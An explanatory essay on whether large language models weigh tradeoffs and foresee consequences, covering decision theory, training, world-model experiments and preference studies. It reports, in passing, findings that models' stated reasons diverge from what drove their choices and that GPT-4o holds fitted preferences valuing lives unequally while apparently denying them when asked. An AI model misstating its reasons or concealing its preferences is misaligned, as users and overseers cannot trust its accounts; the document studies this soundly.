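# Do Large Language Models Understand Tradeoffs and Consequences?

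## What it means to understand a tradeoff

In September 1772 Benjamin Franklin answered a letter from the English chemist and clergyman Joseph Priestley, who had asked whether he should accept a new post. Franklin thought he knew too little about the circumstances to recommend anything, so he described how he made such decisions himself. He divided half a sheet of paper into two columns, "Pro" and "Con", and spent three or four days noting reasons on each side. After listing them all, he estimated the weight of each. He then crossed out reasons that seemed to balance each other, such as one for and one against, or one for and two against, until he could see which side had any left.

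The first step of Franklin's method is to list the arguments on each side, and the second is to weigh them. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are very good at the first step. If someone asks one whether to change jobs, it will produce arguments on both sides within seconds, often more than the person had thought of. It is harder to tell whether the model also weighs those arguments and foresees where each option would lead, because its prose can be just as fluent when the choice is careless. The answer matters because many people use AI to help make decisions. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

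Researchers can define and test the abilities that a good choice requires without first settling whether some critics are right that a system trained to predict text cannot understand anything.

### From a list to a choice

A project might have two options, each scored out of ten for speed and safety. Option A scores 8 for speed and 5 for safety, while option B scores 4 for speed and 8 for safety. The pros and cons are that A is faster and B is safer. One way to choose between them is to multiply each score by a weight, which represents how much that consideration matters relative to the other, and add up the results for each option.

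| | Speed | Safety | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Option B | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Suppose option A scores 8 for speed and 5 for safety, while option B scores 4 for speed and 8 for safety. A wins if speed and safety have equal weight, but B wins if safety gets enough extra weight, even though the pros and cons haven't changed. If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 5 + 3*w* and B's is 8 − 4*w*, so the two options tie when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone could describe both options fully and accurately without telling the reader whether the weight on speed is above or below 0.43.

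A tradeoff is a choice in which each option is better than the other in at least one respect that matters. For their test problems in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) likewise kept only pairs in which each option beat the other on at least one attribute. Without that condition, one option may be at least as good as the other on every attribute, and then you can choose it without weighting the attributes.

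We can also express a weight as a rate of exchange. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. Moving from A to B loses 4 points of speed and gains 3 points of safety. At equal weights, a point of safety makes up for a point of speed, so the move is a net loss. With weights of 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety, the 3 points of safety make up for 7 points of speed, well over the 4 lost.

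A weight depends on the scale as well as on the importance of what it measures. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts overlook the scale and set weights by importance alone. Suppose the ten points for speed in the example cover the difference between delivery in a day and delivery in a week. If someone redraws the scale to run from a day to a year, each point covers far more time, so the weight on speed has to rise even though nobody cares more about speed. A language model will readily write that "safety matters more than speed", but this does not state a weight because it does not specify how much safety is being compared with how much speed.

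Researchers can also estimate weights from choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) asks language models to balance the average waiting time at a group of health care units against the units' weekly opening hours. The model takes the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The instructions contain no numerical weights, and the researchers infer one from the model's choices between pairs of arrangements. They also check whether waiting times and opening hours predict the choices any better than the order in which the two arrangements appear. If order predicts the choices equally well, there is no meaningful weight to estimate.

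This arithmetic doesn't determine which weights are right. The weights come from the person the decision is for, and two people with the same facts can reasonably choose differently. A model that gives advice without knowing the person's weights has to ask for them, guess them or use its own, and a reader may not notice which it has done.

### Probability, stakes and later effects

The scores for A and B were certain, but the results of most important decisions are not. The usual tool for comparing uncertain options is expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts an example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1738). A lottery ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli argued that a rich man has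 good reason to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats but a pauper does not, because extra money is worth less to people the more they already have.

Decision theorists capture that difference by replacing the ducats with utilities. A utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for the person the decision serves. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

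In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry with one has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes and the chance of rain stay the same, but the walker should leave the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8, or 4.4, and taking it yields only 4.

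The two sets of numbers differ in the size of the gaps between outcomes. With the first set, the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds one half, and with the second, only when it exceeds two thirds. A model could therefore get every probability right and rank every outcome correctly but still give bad advice because it misjudged how much worse one outcome was than another.

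An outcome also has consequences of its own. Frédéric Bastiat (1850) wrote in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* that a law or a habit produces a series of effects, of which only the first is immediate and visible, and that a good economist also takes account of the ones that must be foreseen. The first-order effect of an act is the one it produces directly. A second-order effect arises because people or systems respond to the first. If a clinic opens for longer, the first-order effect is that waiting times fall. If the short wait then draws in people who used to stay at home, and the queue grows again, that is a second-order effect. Bastiat's category of effects that must be foreseen is broader, because it also includes delayed effects that are not anyone's response, such as a roof leaking after ten years because it was built with cheap materials.

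Second-order effects matter in a tradeoff because they change the outcomes being weighed. For example, someone may give waiting times the right weight but forecast them incorrectly by assuming that the number of patients is fixed.

### Good writing, good decisions and good results

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a medical case that helps separate three things people tend to conflate when they use the word "good". A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with the operation. The man recovers in one version of the case and dies in the other.

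The decision is the same in both versions because the physician knew the same things when making it. It also looks reasonable on the numbers given. If the extra five years go to those who survive surgery, the average age at death is 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55, or 68.8, compared with 65 without the operation, and the survivors are free of pain. A man who wanted above all to be alive for a wedding next month could still refuse without making a mistake. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". People nonetheless tend to rate such decisions lower when the patient dies, an error known as outcome bias.

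Suppose the man had asked a language model instead, and it had written a page advising against surgery because of the 8% risk, without mentioning the five years or his work. He takes the advice, his pain happens to fade, and he lives to 80. The output quality is high because the page is clear, well organized and persuasive. The decision quality is poor because the choice did not fit what was known and what he wanted when he made it. The outcome quality is excellent, but only through luck. Anyone who graded the model on its prose or on how the man fared would rate it highly despite the poor decision.

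Decision analysts mostly agree that the middle quality is the one to judge, and that it has several parts. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers, compares decisions to hands of poker, where the right play may win only 51% of the time. It tests whether a choice fits the facts, fits the values of the person or organization it serves, is practical, and can change as new information arrives. McCombs School of Business' *Decision Quality* lists six elements, including realistic alternatives, clear values and tradeoffs, and sound reasoning. The last element, commitment to action, is easy to overlook in language models because for a long time they only wrote text.

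### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage rewards something slightly different. They start with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. In pretraining, they feed it a very large amount of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is called a base model. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model is generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. Given a question about surgery, it may continue with an answer or with more questions like those on a patient forum.

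Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence for training on human ratings. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. The model then generates several responses to the same request, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people will prefer. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from a reference version. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they can also check whether an answer is correct and reward the model directly.

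Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a recent leading model, describes a similar training process. The company pretrained the model on public internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to act as an assistant in line with a written statement of values. Paid workers help improve the company's models by choosing between responses, among other tasks.

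People who rank two responses see the text but rarely see what would happen to someone who followed it, so their ratings most directly affect output quality. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, a single comparison also doesn't record how strongly the person preferred one response, and the umbrella case depended entirely on strength of preference. Rewards for correct answers do affect the choice itself, but there is no answer key for trading speed against safety. These limits are a reason to test models, but they don't show that models choose badly. A model may well have learned some skill at weighing tradeoffs from the many human deliberations in its pretraining text, or from practice on problems with checkable answers.

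A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps, called written reasoning or chain of thought, take extra computation each time someone uses the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without written reasoning using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without written reasoning wrongly answered "sugar cube" and justified it line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and correctly settled on a coffee bean, though its explanation was less tidy.

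A model that reasons in writing can take Franklin's second step, but it won't necessarily do so. The same report notes that reasoning systems sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive steps.

### Abilities that a test can separate

"Understanding a tradeoff" is too broad to measure with a single test. It can be divided into at least six narrower abilities, and researchers can define in advance what failure would look like for each one.

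| Ability | What a tester can do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Holding steady weights | Repeat the choice, swap the order of the options, or reword it with the facts and stakes unchanged | The choice changes anyway; when wording is the cause, this is a framing effect |
| Responding to relevant facts | Change one fact that matters and leave the rest alone | The choice stays the same however large the change |
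| Combining probability with stakes | Vary the odds and the utilities separately | The model follows the likeliest outcome and ignores a rare disaster, or fixes on the disaster whatever its odds |
| Giving the reasons that operated | Compare the stated reason with the driver, the consideration that best explains the model's choices over many cases | The two differ |
| Foreseeing effects | Ask what each option will lead to, including how people will respond | The forecast stops at the first effect |
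| Acting on what is foreseen | Compare the model's forecast with its own choice | The model predicts a serious harm and picks that option with nothing to offset it |

A model may have some of these abilities and lack others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that two DeepSeek models, when choosing between patients who differed in age, health and drinking habits, consistently favored the younger patient, no matter how much the patients differed in the other two attributes. The models would have scored perfectly on a test that only repeated the question, but their choices showed no tradeoff between age and the other attributes. One could defend a strict rule of favoring the younger patient, though most of the human respondents in the study did not apply one. But the models would not suit a hospital that wanted all three attributes to count.

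Freedman and Toni found a different split in small models from four families, between how the models made choices and how they explained them. They fitted a simple formula, with one weight for each attribute, to each model's choices. The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on problems it had not been fitted to, so the models were evidently weighing the attributes fairly consistently. But when asked which attribute had mattered most, the models named the most influential one according to the formula only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the formula, since it infers each attribute's influence from the models' choices. Even so, a record of these models' past choices would have been a better guide to their next choices than their stated reasons.

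## Whether a text predictor can understand what it writes about

Some critics think that tests of separate abilities cannot show understanding, because of the way language models learn. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
2. A model that learns to predict text learns patterns of form, such as which words tend to appear near which others, and nothing more.
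3. Understanding requires a grasp of what the words refer to and of what causes what.
4. Therefore, the model does not understand what it writes about.

The words "nothing more" are essential because a model might also learn something else, even if patterns of form were enough for prediction.

### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Bender and Koller made the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate. Someone who says "Open the window!" is talking about a window, and a listener understands by working out what the speaker wants. They argue that a system that receives only forms has no evidence about what those forms relate to,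 and that more text would not help.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus repeats something B used to say in reply to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!"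 when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

Bender and Koller use the story to argue that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Not every argument of this kind makes such a prediction. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment (1980), a man follows rulebooks to answer questions in Chinese so well that nobody outside can tell he doesn't speak it. A current assistant can give sensible advice about bears, but that alone does little to settle whether Bender and Koller are right, because its training text contains far more about bears than A and B ever sent down the cable.

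*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the skeptical view its most famous name by describing a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which joins sequences of words according to how often they occurred together in its training data, without reference to meaning. In its account, any meaning comes from the reader, just as A supplied the meaning of "Cool idea, great job!"

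For someone who wants advice, the part of the argument about causes matters more than the part about reference. Experiments can investigate whether a system can work out what will happen if someone does something new, whereas one can always insist that a system that answers every question about coconuts still doesn't mean coconuts by the word.

### Training on more than text

The first premise, that models are trained only to predict text, is no longer true of the models most people use. Developers also reward them for responses that people prefer and for answers that turn out to be correct. Bender and Koller limited their claim to language models, which they defined as systems trained only to predict strings. They accepted that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from examples labeled to show how one passage relates to another.

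One of Bender and Koller's replies to critics shows how hard it is to separate form from everything else. They had argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to run a program, because it would see only the code and never what the code does. Critics pointed out that that code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means, but said it would then have partial grounding, a link to something beyond form. By that standard, much ordinary text is also partly grounded. For example, readers' comments under a recipe record what people did and how it turned out.

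However, the extra training connects only some of a model's words with what they describe. When a developer rewards a model because its program passed a test, the reward connects the code with what happens when it runs, but no comparable signal connects the words "a year of pain" with the experience. A model must learn most of what it knows about such things from what people have written, so it still matters what prediction alone can teach.

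### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued against the second premise in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2023. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues, in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. To predict that name well, he said, a model has to have followed the clues. He also claimed more generally that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text" in order to capture the statistics of text really well (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

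The example shows that perfect prediction would require solving the crime, but not that training teaches a model to do so. The name is one word in a whole novel, so getting it wrong adds very little to the model's total prediction error. The model could also guess the name correctly fairly often from the genre's conventions, for instance that the first suspect is seldom guilty. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

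To find out what prediction teaches, researchers have trained small networks on artificial worlds whose rules they know completely, then looked for a world model inside the networks. Researchers who study how networks work internally usually define a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data (*MetaOthello*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, the definition is more demanding and requires a model that predicts what each action will lead to.

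### Othello

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs flip to the player's color, so whether a move is legal depends on the colors of the discs already on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or E6, with no description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without games that open at C5, which make up about a quarter of all possible games.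 Its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%.

They then used probes to test whether the network represents the board internally. A probe is a small separate classifier. It takes the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its prediction, and learns to classify a particular square as empty, black or white. If it does well on positions it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about the board. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got more than 25% wrong on a network with random parameters.

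A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activations directly. Partway through the network's calculation, they adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different board, such as one with a disc changed from white to black. The network's predictions shifted toward the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though the moves in its input still led to the original one. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to make its predictions.

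These probes were fairly complex, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves rather than reading it all from the network. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe can read the board, and researchers can steer the network's predictions by adding and subtracting simple vectors.

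The Othello result is a counterexample to the second premise as a general rule, because a network trained only to predict sequences learned to represent the state of a board it never observed. *MetaOthello* cites similar findings for chess-playing models and for large language models' representations of space and time. But the world model a network learns may still be a poor one.

### Good directions from a bad map

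*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual tests can miss serious faults. It describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves is therefore not evidence that a program keeps track of where the discs are.

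The main experiment used records of taxi rides in Manhattan to create turn-by-turn directions on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. The first network found the true shortest path for 97% of new test journeys.

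If a network has a correct map, two routes that end at the same intersection should leave it with the same legal ways to continue. The "same-place score" below measures how well the network meets this standard, with 1 being perfect. The researchers also added detours by giving each turn the network chose a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location recovered by probe | Same-place score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
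|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

All three networks did extremely well on the older measures, but the two trained on efficient routes could hardly handle detours. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional slips do not fully explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

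The network trained on random walks may cope better because the walks visit places that no sensible driver would. In Othello, the network trained on random legal games also did well on the stricter tests, while the one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different ones. This could be a problem for advice, because people mostly write about sensible choices, and a person who needs advice may already have made a different kind.

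Some of the taxi networks' trouble came from their design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a new version of the experiment using networks with 48 layers of computation, compared with 12 in the smaller of the original networks. The extra depth improved performance substantially, but widening the layers hardly helped. The new version also avoided test journeys that needed longer planning than those in training, so the results are not directly comparable.

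Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in eight general-purpose language models released by 2024. They gave the models logic puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole seating plan. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

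### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law can also be used to answer questions unrelated to the shape of an orbit.

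Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network would take the same step. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to predict forces. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples, because the force follows from the masses and positions.

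The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a formula-searching program to find the law of gravity the predictions implied, and it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass. As a check, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

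They also ran a small test on three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law of gravity surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, which made the task harder. The test used only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

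In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

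The networks learned different descriptions of the orbit depending on how many past positions they could use. When they could use the last 100, a simple probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When they could use only the last two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). The networks that could use more positions also predicted orbits better, so training them to predict well favored Kepler's description over Newton's.

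An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions accurately predicts where it will go as long as nothing disturbs it. But the ellipse would be little use for predicting what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, which requires knowing the forces on the planet. Making a decision is more like the second case, because it requires predicting what will happen if someone changes something. A language model could therefore be very good at predicting how stories like a user's usually go and still be a poor guide to what a particular action would do.

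Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test in which the network learns a new task from a few examples. Their probes show that information about forces is present in the network, but not that the network would use it to answer a new question.

### Knowing the definition

When a person can define a concept correctly, we usually assume they can also apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models. They named the failure to apply a correctly defined concept after Potemkin villages, facades built to make a place look prosperous. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

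"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Several of the concepts matter directly for decisions, including the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept they had defined correctly, they were asked to judge whether an example fitted it, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. They failed at producing examples 40% of the time and at editing them equally often. They misjudged examples about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 represents random guessing between yes and no.

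The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later asked the same models whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. The reasoning models contradicted themselves much less often, and o3-mini did so in fewer than 2% of cases.

These mistakes may not be unique to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make them, but they support this with examples rather than by giving people the same tasks. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable. The method still applies to newer models. Finding out whether a model can use a concept requires giving it cases, because a good definition is only weak evidence that it can.

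### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on a goal and what has happened so far. The model is the more demanding kind of world model, which gives the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to each possible next state.

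The proof uses the fact that choices reveal beliefs about probabilities. Suppose a robot sometimes has to push a sticky door, and we want to know what it has learned about the chance that a push will open the door. We give it two ways to achieve a goal. It can raise its left arm now and succeed if the door opens on at most 30 of the next 100 pushes, or raise its right arm now and succeed if the door opens on more than 30. A competent robot raises its left arm if the chance is below about 0.3, and its right arm if it is above. By repeating this with other thresholds, we can work out the chance from the robot's choices alone.

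Real agents are imperfect, so the theorem allows for some failure. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its maximum failure rate, which means that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of some result is *P*, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices will be wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

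If an event has a probability of one half and an agent makes no avoidable errors, its model's estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1 when goals have up to 51 steps, and by at most 0.01 when they have up to 5,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can do its task perfectly even if its choices give no information about the probabilities.

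The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed the last two assumptions, although agents that choose at random must have a failure rate below one half.

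The theorem does not establish whether any particular language model is such an agent. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths had a goal and usually reached it, but a few detours were enough to make them fail, so they were not competent across the range of situations the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues also note that they proved a world model exists in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan.

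The bound is also weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 times, the maximum error for an agent with 51-step goals is about 0.006, or six times the probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and have learned almost nothing about an unlikely disaster. Every goal in the theorem is either achieved or not, so the agent only has to choose whichever option is more likely to succeed, without deciding how much of one good thing to give up for another.

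### Planning inside a language model

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial worlds, but Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a version of the model in which parts of the network were replaced with more interpretable components called features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable idea. They used this version to trace how the model produced particular answers, then checked their explanations by changing the features in the original model.

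In one case, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" by writing a second line that ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green". The model had chosen the last word of the second line in advance and written toward it, even though it produces only one word or part of a word at a time.

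In another case, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". This suggests the model was combining two facts rather than recalling a familiar phrase.

These results are hard to explain if a model only strings together words that often appear near each other. But choosing a rhyme a line ahead is a very small plan, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

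### New problems in mathematics

Mathematics is another test of the claim that language models only recombine their training text. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students, by solving five of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that its model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

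The problems were new, so the models had no published solutions to copy. Text that merely sounds right is also unlikely to be a valid long proof, because one false step can ruin it. Skeptics may be right that Olympiad problems resemble those of earlier years and that the models combined known techniques in new ways. But human contestants do the same, and nobody takes it as a sign that they don't understand mathematics.

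The proofs are weaker evidence that a model can understand the choice facing the bypass patient from the previous section, who had to weigh an 8% risk of death against five more years of life and relief from pain. A model working on a theorem can try thousands of approaches, and a proof checker will reject the ones that fail. A model that is good at proofs may well be good at the parts of the patient's problem that have right answers, such as estimating his average life expectancy with and without surgery. But no checker can determine how much a year without pain is worth to him, however many arguments the model writes for and against the operation.

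## Whether models weigh options consistently and by the facts of the case

A good adviser needs to be both consistent, making the same choice when a case is reworded, and responsive, making a different choice when a fact that matters changes. A model can easily have only one of these qualities.

Suppose a model answers "no" to everyone who asks whether to take out a loan. It is perfectly consistent, since rewording the question never changes its answer, but it gives the same answer to a gambler chasing losses and to a nurse who needs a car to reach a better job. Another model might base its advice closely on income and interest rates, yet change that advice when the user lists the options in a different order. A test that only reworded questions would rank the first model higher, although most people would get better advice from the second.

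### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran one of the largest tests of consistency. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a set of 500 outcomes that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The models could only answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each model most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

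They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries, their method represents each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have the same mean, the model should choose each half the time. If the top of the fraction equals the bottom, it should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The researchers adjusted the means and variances to match the observed choices as closely as possible, then checked how well the result predicted the model's preferences. The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger.

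No set of utilities can fit circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that someone trading with a model with such preferences could systematically extract money from the person it acts for, for example by charging a small fee for each swap. A model that tossed a coin to choose between each pair of outcomes would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%.

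The researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options, and placed the questions after long passages of unrelated software code. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions.

A model can weigh options consistently but badly. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

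### What a fitted utility leaves out

Even the best models in the study sometimes chose "A" regardless of which option was listed first. GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Its choices at $1,000 and $10,000 support this and show that the model responds to the size of the sum.

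But the researchers averaged over both orders before they fitted the utilities, while a user normally asks once. Given a choice between the money and the car, the model will recommend whichever one the user lists first. If the model is indifferent, neither answer is a mistake, but the user sees a firm recommendation and can't tell that the model had no preference.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then tested whether the rankings affected anything else the models did. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the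 work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

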